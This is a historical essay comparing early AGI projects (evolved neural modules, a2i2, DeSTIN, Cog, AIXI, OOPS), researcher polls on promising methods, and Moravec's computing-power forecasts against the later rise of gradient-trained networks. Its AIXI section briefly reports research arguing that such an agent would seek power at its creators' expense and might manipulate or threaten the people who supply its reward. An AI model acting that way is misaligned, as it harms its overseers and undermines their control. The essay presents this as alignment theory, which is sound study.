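Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked in Japan from 1992, planned to build a brain from small neural circuits, or modules, each evolved separately. His chapter in the 2007 book edited by Goertzel and Pennachin describes the machine he used. Each module grew inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, and a string of about 100,000 bits determined where its neurons sat and which way their branches grew. To evolve a module, the machine tested about a hundred circuits against a target signal, deleted the worst, and copied the best with random changes. It repeated this for several hundred generations, and the whole process took a few seconds. The machine could store 64,000 finished modules with a total of 75 million neurons, and it was supposed to control a robot kitten, "Robokitty", with 23 motors.

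In 1993 de Garis set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons. In 2002 he still expected the world's first artificial brains "within the next few years". By then his laboratory in Brussels, Starlab, had gone bankrupt in the dotcom crash. The machine's builder, who had not received full payment, switched it off over the internet. De Garis planned a successor in Utah, later moved to China, and retired without building the brain he had forecast.

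Bankruptcy explains why the kitten never walked, but the design had a deeper problem. De Garis's machine had room for more than a hundred times as many neurons as AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, which had about 650,000, but it had no way to train them together. People had to choose a function and a target for each of the 64,000 modules and then decide how to connect them. At half an hour per module, the time he allowed, that comes to 32,000 hours. Evolution also made poor use of each trial, because a single score for a circuit doesn't show which of the 100,000 bits to change, while back-propagation gives a direction for every connection.

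De Garis saw part of this himself, writing that it would become "humanly impossible" to design and evolve a million modules one at a time and that engineers would have to automate the job. He was right, but he had no method for automating it.

### Two neural designs from inside the AGI community

Peter Voss's company Adaptive A.I. built a system known as a2i2. In the same 2007 book, Voss describes a single network of nodes and links that stored every pattern the system met. If a new pattern was close enough to an old one, the system merged the two by "nudging" the old one. Otherwise, it added a node. Voss tested the system in simple two-dimensional worlds, where it had to learn to watch for intruders, name objects or find its way through a maze. The system ran on one ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory.

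Voss knew about gradient-trained networks but chose a different approach. He called back-propagation one of the most powerful training methods but complained that it suited batches of prepared data better than learning from one experience after another. He also wanted to reach animal-level intelligence first, and called work on language, robotics or formal logic at that stage "a costly sideshow". He sorted AI researchers in four steps, each time dismissing 80% of those who remained as having the wrong aims, beliefs or concepts, which leaves one in 625, though he admitted this was a caricature. He expected practical AGI capabilities "in the foreseeable future".

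They did not come from a2i2. Voss's later companies, SmartAction and Aigo, sold systems that hold conversations with customers, even though a2i2 had put language off. His advice to delay language was probably his most serious mistake. Text turned out to be the most accessible large record of what people know, and networks could learn from it without first reaching animal-level intelligence.

Voss's complaint about batch learning has held up better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, still lists continual learning among the clear weaknesses of current models. Voss correctly identified a weakness of gradient-trained networks, but he wrongly inferred that AGI researchers should avoid them.

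Itamar Arel, a co-author of the 2012 paper on mapping human-level AGI, came closer to the winning method. In 2009, three years before AlexNet, he and his colleagues at the University of Tennessee introduced DeSTIN, which they called a deep learning architecture. DeSTIN is a pyramid of identical nodes. Each node at the bottom receives a small patch of an image, groups the patterns in it into clusters, and learns which cluster tends to follow which. It passes its current estimates to a node above, which takes several such outputs as its own input and sends context back down. Arel hoped to add a second part that would learn from rewards which actions to take, so that the resulting agent could both perceive and act.

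The published claims for DeSTIN concerned scaling up to images and other rich data, and included no date for AGI. The design had many layers and learned from raw input, and its developers cared about size. But each node mostly learned to describe its own input, so no single error measure guided learning across the whole hierarchy. Goertzel's team tried DeSTIN as a vision system for OpenCog, but it never became a standard method. Arel later co-founded a company that automated restaurant orders by voice. Among the backers of the neural AGI designs here, DeSTIN's showed the best judgment about the general direction, though they were wrong about how to train it.

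### Robots and creatures that learn by living

In 1993, Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein started work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Cog, a humanoid robot with a torso, head, eyes and arms. They planned for it to learn to think by building on its bodily experience, and for people to teach it by responding to it as they do to a baby. Researchers got Cog to follow moving things with its eyes, point at objects and turn a crank, but it never got from skills like these to abstract thought. They had stopped developing it by 2003, and it is now in the university's museum.

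One obstacle was that robots collected experience in real time and needed separate engineering for each new skill, so ten years in a laboratory produced far less data than a language model is trained on.

Artificial-life researchers could run their worlds faster, but the results were similar. Steve Grand's *Creatures* (1996), which was successful as a game, let players raise and breed small animals called norns. Each norn had about a thousand neurons, a simulated body chemistry and genes that it passed on, and it learned which actions relieved hunger, pain or boredom. From 2001 to 2006 Grand built a robot baby orangutan, Lucy. He hoped it would learn as a human infant does, and it did learn to point at a banana. Tom Ray's Tierra was a population of programs that copied themselves and competed for a computer's time and memory. Parasites quickly evolved in it. Ray hoped that a version spread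 over many computers would produce an explosion of more complex forms, but it did not.

Brooks compared his own approach with its rivals in his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*. He assessed symbolic AI, neural networks, traditional robotics (which relies on maps and geometry) and his own behaviour-based robotics, in which many simple reactions run at once without a central model of the world. He rated each from one to three on six abilities, including spatial understanding and coping with ambiguity. Every approach totalled eight or nine points. He thought all four were poor, since the lowest possible total was six and he gave a human child 600.

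The numbers are partly a joke, but he gave specific reasons for them. He thought neural networks were the best of the four at getting meaningful symbols out of sights and sounds, but terrible at spatial understanding. He wrote that they had never been "a complete system", only parts of other systems. His main example was a 2014 Google program that correctly captioned a photograph of people playing Frisbee but could not have answered questions about what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. He claimed commercial success for his own approach, with more than 20 million robots in people's homes, though he acknowledged that most were vacuum cleaners.

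Brooks was right about the captioning program, but his example was a poor guide to what networks could become. An ordinary AI assistant in 2026 can look at that photograph and answer all his questions. He suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, which now looks far too long, at least for the parts that don't need a body. He did warn that whatever made his predictions outdated would be something most researchers didn't yet know about. That was a good guess, since Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, a year earlier, and few people foresaw where it would lead.

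### AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run

Universalists started from the other end, with a definition of a perfect agent. At every step Marcus Hutter's AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action. With slightly simpler notation, it is

$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

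Here $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, $x_k$ is what comes back, including the reward $r_k$, and $m$ is the last step whose reward counts. Each $q$ is a program that might be running the world, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Reading from the right, the last sum covers every program that fits the history so far and a possible future, with more weight on shorter programs. The middle part adds up the rewards in that future. In the alternating sums and maxima, the agent averages over what the world might do and assumes that it will itself choose the best action at each later step.

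Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit the history. In a 10-bit program, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In a 12-bit program, left gives 0 and right gives 5. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 1.0 for going right, so AIXI goes right, even though it assigns a higher probability to the reward being on the left.

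No computer can carry out the rule in general. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing the next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones do. A computer can get closer to the right answer by testing more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close it is.

Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to $l$ bits long that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Its own computing time per cycle is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the factor $2^l$ is roughly $10^{301}$, whereas the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Before the first cycle, AIXItl must also search for proofs, which would usually take even longer.

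Hutter wrote that his theory had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", but nearly all the practical difficulty was in those questions. He acknowledged that removing the factor $2^l$ without losing generality would almost certainly be very difficult, and he set no date for AGI. He also raised an objection that could have undermined the whole approach: evolution may have put so much useful information into human genes that a short algorithm starting from nothing would learn too slowly.

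Hutter's mathematical expectations held up only moderately well. He expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", but he also showed that no unbiased agent can do well everywhere. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to none, with no clue about which is which. Whichever it picks, there is a world in which the choice is ruinous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a further setback. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually learn to act optimally in any computable world, but Hutter and others proved that it may never do so if the way of weighting programs is badly chosen.

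The theory did prove useful, mainly for thinking about AI. Hutter and his student Shane Legg, who had worked for Voss and later co-founded DeepMind, used it to define a measure of intelligence as the average reward an agent would earn across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more. Alignment researchers use AIXI as a model of a very capable agent that they can reason about exactly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats an argument that AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose, and extends the mathematics to agents with other goals. Hutter had pointed out in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who give it.

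AIXI also helps explain why training on text works. If a model gives the next word a probability of one quarter, a compression program can store that word in two bits, or in one bit if the probability is one half. A network that learns to predict text better is therefore learning to compress it better. Solomonoff's predictor, which AIXI uses, is the ideal limit of this process. Genewein and colleagues therefore argue that training a huge network to predict internet text can count as a limited approximation of the universal method.

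Most of that argument came after the networks were working. Hutter and Legg co-wrote the report, which says that universal AI theory was not the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a combustion engine. So the universalists had a good reason in 2003 to treat prediction of arbitrary data as central, but their theory didn't lead them to the transformer or to gradient descent on internet text.

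### OOPS and the upheaval of 2015

Hutter developed much of this theory in the Swiss laboratory of Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wanted universal methods that would run on real machines. Schmidhuber's optimal ordered problem solver, or OOPS, searches for a program that solves a given task. It assigns each candidate a probability and a proportional share of the search time. If a solution has a probability of one in a thousand and takes one second to run, OOPS will find it in about a thousand seconds, times a small constant. It keeps every program that works, and later candidates can call or modify those programs.

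Schmidhuber first tested OOPS on a toy task, writing a row of 1s followed by an equal number of 2s. *The New AI*, his chapter in the 2007 book, reports that OOPS found a general solution in about a third of a day on a PC. Over the next few days it used part of that solution to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. With 30 discs, the shortest solution takes more than a billion moves. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that other AI planning programs tended to fail above 15 discs because they searched through moves. OOPS instead searched for a program that would generate the moves, and that program is only a few lines long.

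The result was impressive, but it depended on a well-chosen first task. OOPS had more than 70 basic instructions. If all were equally likely, it would have about 1.7 billion five-instruction programs to search through, and each further instruction would multiply that number by at least 70. Reusing old programs helps only if somebody has arranged the tasks so that each solution is a short step from the last. Gradient descent instead improves a bad network a little at a time, with every step building on the previous ones.

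Schmidhuber also forecast a radical change by 2015, extrapolating from a list of great moments in computing history in which the gaps seemed to halve. He called this extrapolation "naive" and "driven by wishful thinking", but he was "confident" that the upheaval, if it came, would involve universal learning algorithms and optimal search through programs. He wrote that the time had come for such search, as opposed to more limited methods such as feedforward neural networks.

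The date Schmidhuber had joked about was close, since deep learning was transforming AI by 2015, but he was wrong about the method he was confident in, because AlexNet was a feedforward network. Although he predicted in a book about AGI that something else would matter more, he had also helped invent LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory and one of the most successful neural designs of the period. He and Sepp Hochreiter published it in 1997, and Google was using it for speech recognition by 2015.

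### Which ingredients each project had

| Project | One objective for the whole system | Gradient descent | Very large data | Very large computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical temporal memory | Partly: each region predicts its input | No | No | No |
| Blue Brain | No | No | Measurements of tissue, not training data | Yes |
| De Garis's evolved modules | No, one target per module | No | No | Yes, for its time |
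| a2i2 | No | No | No | No |
| DeSTIN | No, each node models its own input | Not in the main network | No | No |
| Cog | No | Not as the main method | No | No |
| *Creatures* | No, each norn has several drives | No | No | No |
| AIXI | Yes, total reward | No | None, being a theory | Assumed without limit |
| OOPS | Yes, solving each task fast | No | No | No |

The table shows how little these projects shared with the systems that overtook them. It can't show that their designs were bad in themselves, because its columns are based on the method that won. If evolution had won, the table would have a column for evolution, and de Garis would look prescient. Lack of money explains some of the gaps on the right, since Voss's company could not have bought a supercomputer. But none of the nine projects relied on gradient descent, which was free.

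Some of them chose this deliberately. Hawkins's group thought the brain did not learn that way, Voss wanted a system that never stopped learning, and Schmidhuber wanted to search a larger space. The method's reputation may also have put people off. AGI researchers had defined their field against narrow AI, and in the 2000s gradient-trained networks were a familiar tool for narrow jobs such as reading handwritten digits, so it was natural to assume that general intelligence would need something less ordinary. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who kept working on such networks, mostly worked outside the AGI community.

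### Who gets the credit

The emergentists were right if their view is read broadly, since a language model is made of billions of simple parts and nobody programmed its abilities. But that reading gives equal credit to Tom Ray's self-copying programs, DeSTIN and Markram, and it credits Hawkins and Voss for the success of a training method they had rejected. If we count only people who backed large networks trained by gradient descent on a general objective, almost no named AGI project before 2012 gets credit.

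A fairer test is where a student would have ended up by following each researcher's advice in about 2009. Arel's student would have been building layered networks that learned from raw images, and could have switched to the winning method within months. Hutter's student would have had a good theory of prediction and reward but no practical way to apply it. De Garis's student would have learned mainly about programmable chips. A student of Voss or Hawkins would have learned to distrust back-propagation just before it became the most useful technique in the field.

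Arel did best on this test and Hutter did reasonably well, although both would have scored the same as Goertzel if the only question had been whose system reached AGI first. The test also distinguishes between researchers who are all labelled "emergentist". In 2009, readers could tell very little from the words "neural" or "brain-inspired" about whether a researcher expected one network, one objective and a great deal of data to be enough.

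## What polls of AI researchers said about promising approaches

People who build AGI systems have reasons to overrate their own designs. Polls are a partial check on this because some respondents were students, critics, or researchers with no AGI project of their own. Two polls, from 2009 and 2012–13, included direct questions about methods.

### Twenty-one people at AGI-09

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC for researchers who wanted to build AGI. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

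One question was about the kind of software behind the first AGIs. Respondents could choose an integrative design, which combines several methods, or a single method: neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, or a large store of hand-entered knowledge. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that a majority favoured the integrative design. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article about the same poll, adds that no single method had strong support from more than a few people, and that probability theory had the most support.

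The majority support for the integrative option is hard to interpret because that option included all the others. Someone who expected AGI to be mostly a neural network with a little logic added could have chosen it. Ben Goertzel had also helped to found the conference series and was building an integrative system himself, so the audience was probably more favorable to such designs than AI researchers in general. The low support for neural networks is clearer evidence, since anyone who thought they were the main route could have said so. The group judged robotics well. A few people were highly optimistic about it, but the rest thought AGI probably didn't need it, and language models have since learned a great deal without bodies.

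### What $100 billion a year would change

The pollsters also asked how much sooner AGI would arrive if research on it received $100 billion a year, though because of a typo some respondents read $1 billion. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the hypothetical funding changed respondents' estimated dates by only a few years.

Several respondents thought that so much money would slow the field, because scholars would turn to administration and getting rich. Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people. Some recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project and preferred modest grants to many groups over a crash programme with one approach. Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts were very likely sincere, since the respondents would have been first in line for the money. This is a good argument for their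 sincerity, but it doesn't show that they were right.

At least one respondent disagreed. In a blog post with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), he wrote that a well-designed project costing two to four billion dollars "almost certainly could succeed in ten years". He proposed giving several teams 10 to 30 million dollars each to start, and then moving money to whichever got the best results.

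The funding question tests belief in scaling better than the question about methods does, though it was not designed to. A person who thought that some known learning method would keep improving with more data and computation should have expected $100 billion a year to bring AGI much closer. Respondents' predicted dates changed little with that funding, so few of them can have thought this. By 2025 a few technology companies were together spending well over $100 billion a year on data centres and chips, largely because neural networks had kept improving as they grew and were trained on more data.

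The sceptics still had reasonable grounds for doubt. Three people built AlexNet with two consumer graphics cards, which is close to the small, capable team many sceptics had in mind. If a government had given out $100 billion in 2009, review panels would probably have spent most of it on the methods then in favour, and this poll suggests that neural networks were not among them. The respondents may well have been right about what the money would have done that year. Their mistake was to think of research money mainly as pay for researchers. The reasons that Goertzel and colleagues quote concern administration, corruption, theory and the slow growth of tools, and none concerns buying computers.

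### Seventeen boxes

For their larger poll, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people and got 170 answers: 72 from participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, 43 from a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 from the hundred most cited AI authors, and 26 from the Greek association for AI. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group but only 29% among the most cited authors and 10% among the Greek researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the poll because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and AGI researchers were the largest group.

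The poll defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents could select any number of approaches that might contribute the most to developing one.

| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
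| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large data sets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Unlisted methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| None (no method will ever contribute) | 17.8% |
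| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

The 39.6% in the fourth row is the share of respondents who ticked neural networks, not the probability that neural networks would succeed. The shares add up to about 474%, or 4.7 ticks per person, whereas the probabilities of rival outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. A tick also doesn't show how confident the person was. A respondent who thought neural networks had a 90% chance of being central to the final system would have ticked the box, and so would one who gave them 15% but saw nothing better. This is also why cognitive science's lead over neural networks (about 81 people to 67) doesn't show that the group thought cognitive science was more likely to work.

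Respondents could tick as many approaches as they liked, so the ones they left out are more informative than the ones they ticked. Three in five did not tick neural networks as an approach that might contribute the most, and nearly two-thirds did not tick large data sets. Still, neural networks got almost twice as many ticks as logic, so opinion had already moved a long way from the view behind Cyc.

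The wording of the options mattered a good deal. "Embodied systems" got more than eight times as many ticks as "robotics", although most embodied systems are robots. Bayesian nets, a standard tool for reasoning with probabilities, came last, whereas probability theory had been the most popular single method at AGI-09. Broad names seem to have attracted people who would not have ticked a specific technique. In *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, PT-AI's collection of respondents' remarks, one person wrote that the list should have had a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks. That person may have been closer to the eventual answer than many who ticked the neural-network box, but the percentages don't capture this. Another wanted to combine logic, swarms and evolution, but left "integrated cognitive architectures" blank because the term seemed to mean something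 else.

About 30 people (17.8%) ticked "no method will ever contribute", yet when asked for dates, only two respondents said that the chance of such a machine would never reach even 10%. A closer match is the 28 who said that it would never reach 90%. Perhaps doubters ticked the most pessimistic option. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke complained in a comment that the list had no option for people who merely doubted that anyone would ever achieve the aim.

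Müller and Bostrom did not put much weight on their poll's question about promising approaches. They asked it partly to get respondents thinking about what AGI would require before estimating when it would arrive, and partly to see whether people who favoured different approaches would give different dates. They called the list of approaches an eclectic mix and the particular options "not of much significance".

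### Where the most cited authors differed

Müller and Bostrom found only one significant difference between the groups. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software, got ticks from 46% of the AGI group and from none of the 29 most cited authors. Chance is a poor explanation. If those authors had ticked the box at the overall rate of 29%, the probability of getting no ticks at all would have been

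$$(1 - 0.29)^{29} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about one in 20,000. The AGI group's enthusiasm may have had a local cause, since its members had just met in Oxford, where Bostrom's institute had published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. So far the most cited authors look right. Brain emulation has contributed almost nothing to today's systems.

The lack of other significant differences is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a group of 29, support for neural networks could have been nearly 20 percentage points above or below everyone else's without counting as significant. Müller and Bostrom wrote to the most cited authors in May 2013, about seven months after AlexNet's victory, so this group was the most likely to have noticed it. These authors may have favored neural networks noticeably more than the philosophers, whom Müller and Bostrom polled in November 2012, but the poll was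 too small to show whether they did.

### How many people chose networks, hardware and data together?

The method that succeeded needed neural networks, fast hardware and a great deal of data. The poll had a box for each, so it is tempting to ask how many respondents saw the whole combination coming. If the three ticks were independent of one another, the share who chose all three would be

$$0.396 \times 0.373 \times 0.355 \approx 0.052,$$

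or 5.2%, which is about nine people.

The published percentages are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 35.5% of respondents choosing all three of networks, hardware and data. The percentages fit a total of 169 people, of whom about 67 ticked networks, 63 hardware and 60 data, making 190 ticks. If 21 people ticked two of these boxes and everyone else ticked one, nobody chose all three. At the other extreme, all 60 people who ticked data could also have ticked the other two. The true share is probably above the 5.2% expected if the choices were independent, because some people tick more boxes than others, and because someone who thinks data important has a reason to want the hardware to process it. Müller and Bostrom put the individual answers online, and counting them would give the exact share.

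None of these polls asked whether existing kinds of neural network would be enough if they were thousands of times larger, so even a high count would not show that many people had foreseen what happened. Someone could have ticked all three while expecting the data to go into a hand-designed cognitive architecture with a small neural network for vision.

A few respondents' comments are more informative than the boxes they ticked. The computer scientist Bart Selman wrote that big data, growing processing power, sensors and AI techniques together seemed to be speeding up the field. He described much of what was happening well, though he mentioned machine learning in general rather than neural networks. An anonymous respondent thought that only "automatic learning" was promising, but expected it to take many decades and to need methods nobody yet knew. Another participant, Robert Wenzel, had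 seen no significant progress toward AGI since the 1990s and guessed that an outsider would create it more or less by accident. He said the least about method of the three, but he was right that the main advances would come from outside the AGI community.

### Polls that asked about brains

Three other polls from the period are less useful on methods. One was a live poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that founded the field. The organisers passed the results to Müller and Bostrom. Of the 123 people who answered one question, 41% said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never".

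The poll question that came closest to addressing method was when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Half of the 89 people who answered said it would take at least a hundred years or never happen. They may have been right about neuroscience, but treating their answers as a forecast for AI as a whole assumes that machines have to think the way brains do.

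Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked participants at a small Oxford conference how similar the first human-level machine would be to a human brain. Of the 32 who answered, eight expected brain emulation, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected something completely artificial. These numbers are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It's also unclear which answer language models support, because their artificial neurons are loosely based on real ones but the rest of their design has little basis in biology.

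Participants in that poll gave a median probability of 64.5% that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions of *Jeopardy!*, which it did the following month. They correctly favored Watson, but one event provides very little evidence about their calibration.

In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts. His standard questions were about when human-level AI would arrive and what risks it posed, so the interviews can't be used to count how many experts favoured each approach. *interview series on risks from ai* lists the interviewees, many of whom had worked on logic, theorem proving or cognitive architectures, including Nils Nilsson, Pat Hayes, John Laird (Soar) and Pei Wang (NARS). AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

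### Dates and methods

The same people's predictions about timing can also be scored, at least roughly. At AGI-09, their median dates for an AI passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. In this test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran a Turing test in which people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at once, then decided which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. By 2026 four members of the university's faculty were arguing in *Nature* that AGI had arrived, according to Johnson, writing for the university. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their claim that AI's abilities now go beyond "Turing-test level".

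The 2009 respondents had a longer test in mind than five minutes. When some of them asked, the pollsters told them to think of a one-hour test, because a chatbot might get through a five-minute one with tricks. The community estimate on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) was April 2029 for a long test with well-informed judges. Their 50% date was therefore about 15 years too late for the short test and perhaps 11 years too late for a long one.

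That is a respectable result for a forecast from 2009. Interpolating between the group's median dates gives roughly a 20% chance of a pass by 2025, and events with a 20% chance are not rare. Nine of the 21 expected a pass within 10 to 20 years (2019 to 2029). Some also reasoned well about how AI would reach a milestone. One anticipated a later criticism of language models' exam results, arguing that a machine might pass a third-grade school exam through progress in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

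The group did worse at predicting methods. Most expected an integrative design, but the systems that now pass for human in conversation are neural networks that learned mainly from text. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued that methods should be harder to predict than abilities. It reasoned that many people will pay for a useful ability however it is produced, so there is steady pressure to develop it but much less to use any particular method.

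However, the case for good timing is fragile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, the median date for machines doing most professions as well as people differed by more than 69 years from the median date for the full automation of labour. That gap is much larger than an error of 15 years, so a different definition in 2009 could have made the same group look far too optimistic.

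Agreement between polls isn't much evidence that they were right either. The dates given for a 50% chance of human-level AI were 2040 at AGI-09, 2050 at the small Oxford conference, 2035 for Kruel's interviewees and 2040 for Müller and Bostrom's respondents. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* says the similarity is probably due mostly to people talking to each other and hearing the same famous predictions. Some respondents also answered more than one poll.

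Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave. If respondents had based their dates on how long a favoured method would take, supporters of logic, neural networks and brain emulation should have given different dates. Most of them seem to have had a general sense that AGI was a few decades off, regardless of the method. That sense turned out to be fairly accurate for the Turing test, but we can infer little from it about how well they could judge a research programme.

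## Who expected learning and computing power to succeed

Unlike most people in the polls, a few forecasters had a definite reason for their dates. They argued that computing power would keep getting cheaper, and that AI would improve along with it and reach human level around the time enough power became affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec developed this argument in the most detail, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous. Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, both from the universalist camp, also held versions of it. All four now have a reputation for foresight, though they predicted the cause of progress more accurately than the method.

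### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that researchers lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled coming to disagree while writing programs that judged distance from pairs of images, because the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for that. So he began to estimate how much computing power it would take to do the work of a whole brain.

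Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation in four steps:

1. The human retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS.
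4. Humanlike machines will make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. At the rate at which prices were falling, that would happen in the 2020s.

The first three steps multiply out to

$$10 \times 10^6 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}$$

instructions a second. Moravec checked the figure against Deep Blue, which played chess with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could bring a thirtieth of his brainpower to bear on chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that fraction, and he could have called many other fractions plausible.

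The date depends little on the brain estimate. In a simple model that Moravec offered his critics, a researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year. It needs a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. Starting from 1998, it gets there in 2018, or in 2028 if it doubles every 18 months instead. A brain estimate a hundred times too low would add only seven to ten years. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg suggested a figure a hundred times higher, based on the connections between columns of cells in the cortex.

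It was harder to show that AI would improve as computers did. Moravec's best evidence came from thirty years of computer vision. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 10 it could follow complex grey patches, and with 100 it could follow a road. For programs that read printed text, programmers designed the feature detectors by hand at 10 MIPS, but past 100 MIPS the programs learned typefaces from examples. Moravec concluded that learning of all sorts would become more important.

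He also attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories spent the savings on more machines for more people, so a typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS. If he was right, the slow progress of those thirty years was weak evidence about how well programs would perform once they had more computing power.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems that they thought were limited by knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He didn't explain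 how a machine would get the knowledge, beyond hoping that a growing robot industry would build it up step by step. Hanson's objection was a good one in 1998, but it no longer holds, because language models use computing power to extract knowledge from text.

### What the calculation left out

Moravec's date was for a computer that could run an already trained mind. His estimate left out the computation needed for training, which is far greater. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the computation used to train GPT-3 as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. If one instruction counts as one operation, Moravec's $1,000 computer would have needed 100 years to train GPT-3.

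But he did mention training elsewhere in the 1998 paper, and that passing remark was closer to what happened than his main calculation was. He imagined "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, which would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot. A computer of that size could have trained GPT-3 in about 36 days.

Moravec also thought that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to develop one artificial person when there were plenty of cheap human beings, so AI would have to wait for affordable machines. This was right up to 2012, when AlexNet's creators used two consumer graphics cards, but wrong afterwards. Companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars on training a single model because they can sell copies of the result to millions of customers. Moravec knew that trained programs could be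 copied, but he did not conclude that this would justify the expense. In his exchange with Hanson, he allowed that "maybe Microsoft or someone else" would give researchers much more computing power (Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019), but he expected this to speed up the work only somewhat.

He was mostly wrong about method. He told Sandberg that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". He also expected intelligence to develop through generations of commercial robots, but programs could explain jokes before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen.

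His 1998 date also looks better alone than it does beside his earlier ones:

| When he made the forecast | Power needed, in operations a second | What it would take | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $10^{12}$ | A project on the scale of Apollo | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | About $10^{12}$ | A supercomputer and an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Around 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | $10^{13}$ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
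| 1998 | $10^{14}$ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

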